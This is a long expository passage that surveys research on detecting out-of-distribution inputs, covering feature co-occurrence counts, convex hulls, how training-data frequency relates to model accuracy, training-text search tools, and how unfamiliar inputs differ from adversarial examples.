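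Bertens and colleagues looked for odd records within the data they counted, so every pair they scored had occurred at least once. An OOD detector lacks this advantage because a new input can contain a pair with a count of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count pairs of learned features in text. They use an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model. For each document, they take each latent's highest activation over all tokens and record it as present or absent. Two latents can therefore count as occurring together even when they respond to opposite ends of a document, whereas Clarke and colleagues counted latents that were active on the same token. Longer documents also tend to contain more features.

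Jiang and colleagues rank pairs by normalised pointwise mutual information, which divides the logarithm of the lift by the surprisal of the pair, −log *p*ᵢⱼ. The score ranges from −1, for features that never occur together, to 1, for features that always do. Cow and grass would score 0.30, and cow and beach −0.45. In one test, they hid ten artificial texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian text with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They recovered the correlations using the latents, whereas a language model given the same texts found the correlations only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts.

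In the Pile, latents for questions and answers tended to occur with latents for software. The Pile is a large mix of texts for training language models, and it draws heavily on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, which explains the pattern. A detector based on such counts would treat questions about programming as more familiar than questions about other subjects. That is correct relative to the Pile, but it reflects how people assembled the collection.

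Jiang and colleagues looked for features that occur together more often than chance predicts, which is easier than finding features that occur together less often. If two latents each occur in 1% of 1,000 documents, independence predicts 0.1 documents with both. Finding ten would be strong evidence of a connection, but finding none would be unsurprising. Under independence, the chance of finding none is about e^−*E*, where *E* is the expected count, so a count of zero is significant at the 5% level only when *E* is at least about 3. For two latents that each occur in 0.1% of documents, that requires three million documents.

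### Most combinations have no count

The number of combinations grows much faster than the data. An SAE with 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs and 47 trillion triples. At four bytes per count, a full table of pairs would take about 9 gigabytes, which is manageable, but a table of triples would take about 190 terabytes.

Storage is the smaller problem, because a program only needs to store the combinations that occur. If each of 100,000 documents activates 100 latents, each document contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. Even if no pair repeated, the collection could cover at most 23% of the possible pairs and 0.03% of the triples. In practice common pairs repeat often, so the coverage is far lower.

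Smoothing makes zero counts usable. One simple version adds 1 to both the observed and the expected count before taking the ratio:

smoothed lift = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*E*ᵢⱼ + 1)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of reference examples with both features, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if the features were independent. If the 100,000 photographs had contained no cow on a beach, the smoothed lift would be 1/401 and the pair would add 8.6 bits. A pair that never appeared but had an expected count of 0.1 would add only 0.14 bits. An absence therefore adds little to the score unless the pair was likely to appear under independence.

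The alternative is to ignore most combinations. Bertens and colleagues first select a small set of patterns that together summarise the data, then check pairs only within that set. When they used every pattern that met a minimum frequency, the number of patterns and the running time grew rapidly as they planted more patterns in the data. They acknowledge that a small set may miss anomalies, although theirs missed none that they planted.

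A cruder measure records only whether a combination has occurred at all. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes it as the share of combinations of *t* feature values in the test data that never occur in the training data. A value of 0 means that training covered all of them, and 1 means that it covered none. This measure needs no estimate of probability, but it counts a combination as covered after a single example, so the cow on the beach would pass if the reference data had four cows on beaches.

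In text, the share of combinations that are new rises quickly with their size. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* neighbouring words, tokens or characters. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) illustrates this with a training text containing only "hello" and "world". In "lloyd", one of the five letters is new, as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both sequences of four. The share never falls as *n* grows, because if a sequence occurs in the training text, all its shorter parts do too.

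Ordinary text also contains many new combinations. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) compared held-out text from Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the training text, and found that 6% of word pairs and 31% of triples in the held-out text were new. Both texts came from the same source, so the held-out text was in-distribution by any reasonable standard. Neighbouring words are a special case of co-occurring features, but the same problem arises for other features. If only one in a thousand of the feature pairs in an ordinary document were new, a document with 4,950 pairs would still contain about five new ones. A rule that flags any input with an unseen combination would therefore flag nearly everything. When the combinations include enough features, every input except an exact copy is new.

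### The convex hull has the same trouble

Embeddings consist of continuous numbers, so a geometric test is a possible alternative to counting combinations. The convex hull of the training data is the set of all weighted averages of training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) gives one possible definition, which treats inputs inside the hull as in-distribution and those outside as out-of-distribution, but warns that in many dimensions most points fall outside.

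Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often this happens to ordinary test images. They passed images through ResNet-18, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and kept 10, 20 or 30 randomly selected numbers from its embedding of 512. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images was:

| Images | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
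|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The ImageNet hull was built from about a million training images, yet nearly every test image fell outside it even when each image was described by only 30 numbers. Balestriero and colleagues also cite a theorem for points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. If the number of training points stays below 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, the chance that a new point falls inside their hull goes to zero as *d* grows. At *d* = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

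The cause resembles the counting problem. A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data if some weighted sum of its coordinates exceeds the same sum for every training point. The test therefore covers every possible weighted combination of features, and each added dimension gives an ordinary input more ways to exceed all the training points.

With binary features, the two problems coincide, because an input lies inside the hull exactly when its full combination of features has occurred in the training data. A weighted average of zeros and ones equals 1 only if every number that carries weight is 1, and equals 0 only if each of them is 0. An input can therefore be an average of training examples only if those examples match it in every feature. Balestriero and colleagues use the corners of a cube to show how misleading pictures of high-dimensional data can be. Every corner lies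 outside the hull of the others, but common methods for drawing such data in two dimensions place many corners among the rest.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replies that the hull should be drawn in other coordinates. For example, each new point on a circle lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier points, even if it sits between two close neighbours on the curve. If the points were described by their angle alone, the new point would lie between those neighbours. He trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the 128 activations of their last hidden layer to between four and eight numbers, with almost no loss of accuracy. In those coordinates, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull.

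Both results can be true because they use different features. But coordinates compressed from a classifier of cats and dogs may leave out an aeroplane's wings. Bonnasse-Gahot also doubts that being inside the hull is the right criterion, because a point inside it can still be far from every training example. He prefers to measure how close a point is to the training examples.

*Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) supports measuring an input's distance from the training hull over checking only whether the input lies inside it. The paper considers randomly shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 images. Test images lie outside the hull both before and after shuffling, but the unshuffled images are much closer to it. A yes-or-no test misses this difference, just as recording only that a feature occurred leaves out whether it occurred once or four times.

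### Defining OOD images by weak features

*Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Lei, Ji and Liu, 2025) defines OOD images by the strength of familiar features, rather than by rare features or rare combinations. In its model, each class has two main features, such as wheels and headlights for cars. Each patch of an image contains noise, and may also contain a feature multiplied by a coefficient. A feature's strength is the sum of its coefficients over all patches.

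An in-distribution image has at least one main feature of its own class with a strength of 1 or more. It may also contain minor features, which belong to other classes and have a strength of at most 0.4. For example, a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. An OOD image contains only minor features and noise. The two features of any one class therefore add up to at most 0.8 in an OOD image, compared with at least 1 for the correct class in an in-distribution image. In an ideal classifier, the largest logit follows this total and so separates OOD images from in-distribution ones.

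Counting present features would fail badly on such images. If a feature counts as present at a strength of 0.5 or more, the OOD image has no features. When every feature occurs in fewer than half of the reference examples, an input with no features is the most probable input under independence. The image is unusual only because the main features of all classes are missing at once, and counting pairs of present features can't detect this.

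Lei and colleagues base their definition on two observations. Networks gave OOD images higher logits for some known classes than for others, and the largest logit was lower on average for six OOD collections than for in-distribution images. Both observations fit the model, but it can represent a truly new feature, such as the aeroplane's wings, only as noise.

The theory also predicts better detection than the experiments found. It assumes that a single network learns only one of each class's two features, so the network can mistake an image that shows only the other feature for OOD. If 80% of the images show both features, the bound on this error is about 10%. A network trained to copy the combined outputs of several others learns both features, and the bound falls almost to zero. Yet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, detecting OOD images by their largest logit gave an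 FPR95 of 73.2% with an ordinary network and 72.7% with a network trained to copy others. The bounds assume calibrated logits, but Lei and colleagues explain that real networks give some OOD images unexpectedly high logits.

They correct this by also training on 300,000 images from outside the known classes. An existing method that uses such images reduced the FPR95 to 46.2% for the ordinary network and 46.9% for the copying one. Their method, which lets the network keep some response to the weak familiar features, reduced it to 43.0% and 36.6%. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on OOD images, and a smaller part came from the new account of what those images contain.

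## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones models get wrong

People usually flag OOD inputs because they expect the model to make mistakes on them, but it's less clear that language models do. A forum user defined a "fnurzle" as a pink, round, noisy, corrugated and sparkly glass object 2.5 inches across, and asked a language model what would happen if someone let go of one in a living room. The model answered that it would probably shatter. Almost certainly no training text describes an object with all seven properties, so the prompt was OOD by its combination of features, yet the answer was sensible.

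The answer depends mainly on two features, glass and a fall, which many texts mention together. The colour and corrugation make the prompt more surprising without making the question harder. This suggests that a rare feature or combination matters mainly when the answer depends on it. Several studies that compared counts in the training data with accuracy provide a way to check this.

### Rare numbers, facts and objects

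Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave arithmetic questions to GPT-J, a language model from 2021. They counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, GPT-J's training text. For the conversion from decades to years, they instead counted how often the number occurs close to the word "decade". The gap in the table is accuracy on the most common 10% of numbers minus accuracy on the least common 10%.

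| Task | Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

Even the "rare" numbers occur in the Pile millions of times, so a detector that looks for unseen features would not flag them. Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency causes the difference in accuracy, and common numbers such as 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. Ease of multiplication can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J did more than 20 points better with 24 than with 23. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero to the end, and once the model did this reliably, its accuracy no longer depended on frequency.

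Facts are different because they can't be worked out from a rule. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, rose from 25% with about 10 such documents to above 55% with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since in a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it.

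People who could read the source text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts aren't inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many such documents. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop.

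In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of training images and tested 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency, so going from 100 to 1,000 examples helped about as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000. The pattern held when they removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and also for models trained only on artificial images. They then collected photographs of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake. Accuracy on these was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrower for the larger models.

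More recent studies of language models confirm the trend for facts, with exceptions. In *NanoKnow* (2026), a small model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in at least 51 training documents as when it appeared in one to five. *LMEnt* (2025) compared successive training checkpoints of a model with a billion parameters. The model did better on frequent facts overall, but between checkpoints it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared more than a thousand times in that interval and learned 8% of those that appeared one to ten times. *Rewriting History* (2025) changed the training data directly. Adding documents about a fact generally helped the model learn it, and removing them generally hindered it, but neither always worked.

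How well familiarity predicts accuracy depends partly on which features one counts. A person or place can have several names, so one can count mentions of the entity or occurrences of a particular name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that both counts were related to the accuracy of Pythia-12B, an open language model, but the entity count more strongly. A detector that counts strings may therefore flag a rare spelling of a well-known person's name even when the model can answer questions about that person correctly.

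### Whether combinations matter on their own

A rare combination often contains a rare feature, and that feature alone may explain the error. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) shows how easy it is to confuse the two. A novel metaphor uses a word in an unusual context, so a language model's surprise at the word should reflect the metaphor's novelty. But the word's rarity had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the novelty scores, compared with 0.46 for the surprise of Pythia-70M after 15 billion tokens of training. After only 268 million tokens, the correlation for the model's surprise had been 0.62. It may have fallen because the model was learning to use context, while the scores mostly followed word frequency.

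To isolate the effect of combinations, a study has to compare inputs whose individual features are about equally common. Qu and Xie (2025) approach this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of the lift, in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*. They counted how often 21,718 words, and pairs of them, appear in the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images used to train CLIP. They then generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from an ImageNet class and a second object, and asked CLIP to name the class. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of images with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest.

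PMI divides out the frequencies of the single words, but those frequencies can still differ between pairs. Only pairs of common words can have a very low PMI, so the images with the lowest PMI should contain common objects. CLIP recognises common objects better, so single-word frequency is unlikely to explain the drop. The image generator is a more serious concern because it also learned from a limited set of pictures and may draw unusual pairs badly, as Qu and Xie acknowledge.

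Their second experiment partly avoids this problem. They took real ImageNet photographs and pasted in a small picture of another object, covering at most a tenth of the image. Although the main object stayed the same, accuracy was 10 points lower when the pasted object rarely occurred with it in the captions. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs, but barely changed the relation between PMI and accuracy on the generated images. Larger models reduced the gap on generated images only from 14.8 to 13.4 points.

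Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They tested CLIP on real photographs and captions whose objects had each occurred in its training data, but never all together. CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the caption that matched a photograph. It found the right photograph about as often for new combinations as for known ones, and the right caption slightly less often.

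The geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies predicted CLIP's success. If one object occurs in a million training examples and another in a hundred, their geometric mean is 10,000, far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. One rare object therefore greatly lowers the prediction, and Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that rare objects are what limits CLIP on new combinations.

The main comparisons differ in what they hold fixed:

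| Comparison | What varies | What stays about the same | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razeghi and colleagues, multiplication | Frequency of one number | Nothing | 77.6-point gap |
| Kandpal and colleagues, pairs in fewer than five documents | Frequency of one entity | A low pair count | No correlation |
| Qu and Xie, generated images | PMI of the pair | Single-word frequency, divided out | 14-point gap |
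| Qu and Xie, edited photographs | PMI of the pair | The main object | 10-point gap |
| Wiedemer and colleagues, finding photographs | Whether the full combination is new | Average object frequency | Little difference |

Only the last three comparisons isolate combinations. The one by Kandpal and colleagues does the reverse and isolates the parts. When the person and the place almost never occur together, training on a lot of text about either one doesn't help, so for facts the model has to learn the pair.

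The two studies of CLIP can both be right because they use different definitions and tasks. Wiedemer and colleagues call a combination new if all its objects never occurred together, even when every pair of them is common. By this definition, 89–98% of the test images in the caption-finding task were new, for the same reason that nearly every document contains an unseen combination. Qu and Xie instead look for pairs that occur less often than expected. As for the tasks, recognizing a few objects is often enough to pick out the right photograph, but when the task is to name one object, recognizing the others is not enough. Together, the results support scores such as the smoothed lift, which gives a missing pair much weight only if the pair was likely to appear.

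### What networks do when inputs become unfamiliar

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's outputs often drift towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution. For a classifier, the optimal constant solution is the mix of labels in the training data. If half the training photographs show cats and half show dogs, the probabilities drift towards 50% each.

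Each layer multiplies its incoming activations φ by a matrix *W*, adds a constant vector *b* and applies a function σ:

output = σ(*W*φ + *b*)

Training makes *W* respond to the directions in which the activations of training inputs usually lie. Activations from OOD inputs line up less well with these directions, so *W*φ is smaller, and the effect grows from layer to layer until the constants determine most of the output. Suppose a model shown an ordinary photo of a dog gives "dog" a logit 4 higher than "cat", or a probability of 98%. If the difference is only 1 for an unfamiliar image, the probability falls to 73%, and if there is no difference, it is 50%.

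It would be helpful if a network always became less certain as its inputs became stranger. But if its predictions move toward a constant that matches the label proportions in the training data, it can stay confident. For example, if 90% of the training photographs showed dogs, the network would label very strange images "dog" with about 90% probability.

Kang and colleagues suggest choosing the training goal so that the constant is a cautious action. In one test with ten classes, a network predicted the reward for each choice: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Guessing any class without looking at the image earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is best. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network declined more often, while a standard classifier trained on the same classes almost never did.

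They found this drift toward a constant output across eight data sets of images and text. *Speculations on (near) Out-Of-Distribution (OOD) regimes* cites a publication only for this regime. However, adversarial inputs produced larger activations than normal ones and moved the outputs away from the constant, as did speckled noise on photographs of faces. The network estimating ages from those photographs gave higher ages to noisier ones, perhaps because the unfamiliar speckles resembled wrinkles, which it used to estimate age.

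The evidence also consists of averages over whole data sets, mostly of familiar classes in a new style, so we can infer little from it about a single photograph of an aeroplane. Kang and colleagues measured how far a data set had shifted by training a second model to tell it apart from the training data. They point out that a data set containing only one kind of training image would be easy to tell apart from the training data but still easy to classify. To strengthen the shift in one collection of product reviews, they kept only the OOD reviews that the model had misclassified, which makes those reviews a poor test of whether unfamiliarity leads to error.

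### Searching the training text

If a model's training data are public, anyone can check how much of a text is new. *OLMoTrace* (2025) finds the passages in a language model's answer that occur word for word in its training data, which contain trillions of tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of about 450 tokens. Researchers built it for outputs, but the same search could work on prompts.

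The search uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Finding a phrase is then like looking up a word in a dictionary. Each comparison halves the part of the list that remains, so a trillion positions need only about 40 comparisons. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) describes a similar tool:

1. For each token in the text, find the longest passage starting there that also occurs in the training data.
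2. Discard passages that lie inside longer ones, and in the paper's experiments also those shorter than four tokens.
3. Multiply the frequencies of the tokens in each remaining passage, to identify the passages made of rare tokens.
4. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each passage kept.

The third step treats the tokens as independent, so it can mistake a common stock phrase for a rare one.

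A statement can be unfamiliar even when its parts match passages in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a biography of the singer Celine Dion, whose matches include one passage that ends with "when she won the 1988" and another that begins with "Eurovision Song Contest". A false sentence could join two real passages in the same way. Small changes can also hide a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a program breaks it into short fragments that occur in many documents. *OLMoTrace* still worked well on stretches of seven tokens, but on stretches of more than fifteen it did much worse than a method based on partial overlap.

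*LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares texts by meaning instead. It divides the complete training data of the open SmolLM models into pieces of 512 tokens, retrieves the 100 likeliest matches for each generated text, and then compares those more closely using a method that tolerates paraphrase. The fnurzle prompt would look mostly new under exact matching, but its meaning would probably resemble that of many passages about dropped glass, which fits the model's sensible answer better.

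Most companies do not publish their training data, but counts from another web collection may be a usable substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question in five collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections' counts. Qu and Xie tested a question-answering model built on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data are secret, and its accuracy still correlated with PMI values from LAION-400M. Counts from a web collection are less likely to work for a model trained on private records.

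### Unfamiliar and likely wrong are different measurements

Rarity predicts error best when the model needs the rare feature to recall a fact or recognise an object. It predicts error poorly when a simple rule gives the answer or the prompt supplies the missing information. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving the model a relevant document reduced its dependence on training counts. *NanoKnow* found that even with such a document, the model was still more accurate on frequent answers.

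Models can also get familiar inputs wrong. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small models on a mix of true and false answers. When the false answers followed a consistent pattern and made up 80% of the answers, the model preferred the false answer in 90.4% of cases. Models may learn popular misconceptions in the same way, and counting familiar features would not flag a question about one.

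The published correlations can make frequency look like a better predictor than it is. Qu and Xie report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy on their generated images, but this can only be a correlation between averages over many images. If accuracy rises steadily with PMI, a 14-point gap between the extremes implies a correlation below 0.1 for single images. Udandarao and colleagues and Kandpal and colleagues also average accuracy over groups of similar frequency. These averages show that accuracy is related to frequency, but not that frequency can predict which individual inputs a model gets wrong. Averages over a whole test, in contrast, can understate the effect of frequency. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) warn in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that common evaluation practices hide failures on rare knowledge.

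Suppose a model receives 1,000 inputs, of which 50 are unfamiliar, and gets 40% of the unfamiliar ones and 10% of the others wrong. That makes 20 errors on unfamiliar inputs and 95 on familiar ones. A perfect OOD detector would flag all 50 unfamiliar inputs, which include only 20 of the 115 errors and 30 inputs the model got right. Its AUROC would be 100% for telling familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but about 57% for telling right answers from wrong ones. The first figure is useful for finding gaps in the training data, and the second for preventing mistakes. Measuring the second requires a set of inputs with known correct answers.

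## Telling out-of-distribution inputs from adversarial ones

An adversarial input is one that someone chose or altered to make a model err. Whether a photograph is out-of-distribution depends on the photograph and the reference data, but to call it adversarial we need to know how it reached the model and which model someone wanted it to fool.

Suppose a tourist uploads a photograph of her dog and a classifier makes an ordinary mistake and calls it a cat. If an attacker searches thousands of photographs for one that this classifier gets wrong, finds the tourist's picture and submits it, the same picture is adversarial. The pixels are identical, so no test on the picture alone can tell the two cases apart. Defining OOD inputs by their source has the same problem.

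### The standard definition

Most research avoids the question of intent by considering only small changes to an ordinary input. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual definition. Let *f* be a classifier, *x* an input and ε a small number. The altered input *x*′ = *x* + δ is an adversarial example if

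‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*)

If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer *t*, the second condition becomes *f*(*x*′) = *t*. The change must also preserve the true class, so that a person would still recognise the dog.

The subscript *p* specifies how to measure the size of the change. With *p* = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single number, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. With *p* = 2, the size is the straight-line distance between the two images.

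The definition of an adversarial input refers to the classifier but not to its training data. The same altered image can therefore be adversarial for one network and harmless for another, and the definition does not determine whether the image is out-of-distribution.

### Four cases

An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and separately ordinary or adversarial. For the classifier of cats and dogs, the combinations are:

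| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A spaniel on a lawn | An aeroplane that a user uploads by mistake |
| Adversarial | A clear photograph of a dog that someone picked because the classifier calls it a cat | A photograph of a dog with a faint added pattern that makes the classifier answer "cat" |

Most research on adversarial examples is about images altered by a faint pattern. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether such images stay on the data manifold, the set of realistic inputs that a few underlying variables can describe. They drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them, so they knew which pictures were realistic. After changing the pixels of a picture to fool a classifier, they looked for the closest realistic picture with the same letter and font. It was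 almost always the original, so the change had moved the picture directly away from the manifold. They found the same for handwritten characters, using a crude approximation of the manifold.

Some background pixels have the same value in every handwritten character, so an attack that changes one of them creates a feature with a frequency of zero. Stutz and colleagues conclude that such pictures have zero probability, but Le Lan and Dinh's objection about slight noise applies here too.

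Stutz and colleagues then changed the underlying variables instead of the pixels, for example by rotating a letter slightly. This still produced pictures that the classifier got wrong, though they were much harder to find. For real data sets, they approximated the manifold with generative networks, and the changes included removing the tail of an "8" and the collar of a pullover. Some results were not fully realistic, so the artificial letters provide the clearest evidence.

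More training data reduced both the ordinary test error and the success of these on-manifold attacks, but barely affected attacks on the pixels. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are simply generalisation errors, which the classifier would also make if the same inputs came up by chance.

### Errors among perfectly ordinary points

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, constructed a case in which the inputs are clearly in-distribution. Their data lie on two spheres with the same centre in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. A network has to classify which sphere a point came from. All points on a sphere are equally probable, so even a perfect density model would give no basis for flagging one rather than another.

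A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million test points. A search that kept each point on its sphere then found errors close to typical points. On the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that errors must be this close if there are any appreciable number of them. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

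Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With *n* = 500 and μ = 1%, this is 2.33 / 22.4, or 0.10. Reducing the errors to one in ten million raises it only to 0.23.

The best case for the model is that all its errors lie in one cap around a pole of the sphere. But in many dimensions, nearly all of the sphere's surface is close to its equator. A cap with 1% of the surface reaches to within 0.10 of the equator, so a typical point is near the cap.

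The vulnerability was avoidable, since a simpler network with a form that suits spheres learned a perfect boundary when Gilmer and colleagues gave it fresh points throughout training. The proof concerns spheres, and photographs may have a different geometry. Still, the example shows that an adversarial input can be as probable as any other, and that 20 million random tests can miss errors that a deliberate search finds.

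### Natural photographs that fool classifiers

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong. For ImageNet-A, they downloaded pictures of objects from 200 ImageNet classes and kept only those that two ResNet-50 networks both misclassified, with each network giving the correct class a probability of at most 15%. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. These steps reduced 81,413 dragonfly photographs to 8,925, then 1,452, then 80. The full set has 7,500 images.

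ImageNet-O contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of those classes. One example is a *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which is not among the classes, although the triceratops is.

| | ImageNet-A, accuracy | ImageNet-O, detection |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.5% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| DeiT-base (a larger network of a different design) | 28.2% | 24.8% |

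Ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on usual ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people would get about 90% on ImageNet-A. The detection column gives the area under the precision-recall curve for a detector that uses the classifier's confidence. Guessing gives 16.7% because about one test image in six is OOD. ResNet-50's scores are low because Hendrycks and colleagues chose images that a network of that design handled badly, but networks not used in the selection also did badly. All these networks date from 2021 or earlier.

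Neither label fits these images neatly. The photographers were not trying to fool anyone, but Hendrycks and colleagues selected the photographs for the errors they cause, which makes them adversarial for ResNet-50. If a museum visitor uploads the same picture of a T. rex, it is out-of-distribution but not adversarial.

ImageNet-A is unfamiliar as a collection, but its individual pictures may not be. Hendrycks and colleagues compared sets of images by their Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far apart two sets are in the activations of a network. The distance was about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between ImageNet-A and either of them. The collection has clearly shifted, but selection alone can cause such a shift. Picking the hardest one in every thousand pictures from a familiar source produces an unfamiliar collection, even though every picture in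 it came from that source.

Some of the errors come from features that usually occur together. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and wood with nails. A feeder without a hummingbird may be rare in the training photographs, so counting pairs of features might flag it. Other errors, such as classifying a swimming alligator as a cliff or a fox squirrel, have no obvious explanation of this kind.

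Training a ResNet-50 on small adversarial changes to the pixels did not improve its accuracy on ImageNet-A, which was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Resistance to such changes is thus a different property from the ability to recognise objects in unusual photographs.

### Familiar to a person, unfamiliar to a network

A photograph of a dog with a faint adversarial pattern added to it still shows fur, ears and a lawn, so it is in-distribution if the features are attributes that people name. But if the features are a network's activations, the photograph's activations may be far from those of any training image.

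Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, counted how many latents of a sparse autoencoder were active on images from ImageNet, before and after two kinds of attack on ResNet-18. One attack changes the image in a single step and the other improves the change over many steps. The averages over 100,000 images of each kind were:

| Where in the network | Unaltered | Single step | Many steps |
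|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 36 | 46 | 40 |
| Last stage | 126 | 128 | 351 |

A detector that counts active latents in the last stage might catch the many-step attack, but the single-step attack would produce an almost normal count. The single-step attack stands out more in the first layer. These averages also don't show how many individual images a threshold would catch. In language models, some jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get past a model's refusals) also raise scores based on latents.

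Whether a network's features reveal an attack depends partly on why the attack works, which researchers still dispute.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people can't see. Let the label *y* be +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let a feature *f* give each image a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

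E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change that the attacker is allowed to make:

E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

A feature that passes the first test and fails the second is useful but non-robust. If ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8 and the allowed changes can reduce it by only 0.1, ear shape is robust. A faint texture with an average agreement of 0.3 is also useful, but if the allowed changes can reduce that agreement by 0.5, to −0.2, they can make the texture point to the wrong animal. Standard training uses both features because both reduce the error on ordinary images.

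To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image in CIFAR-10, chose another class as a target, and altered the image slightly until a standard network classified it as the target. They then gave the image the target's label, so a picture that plainly shows a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on the unaltered test images.

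| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

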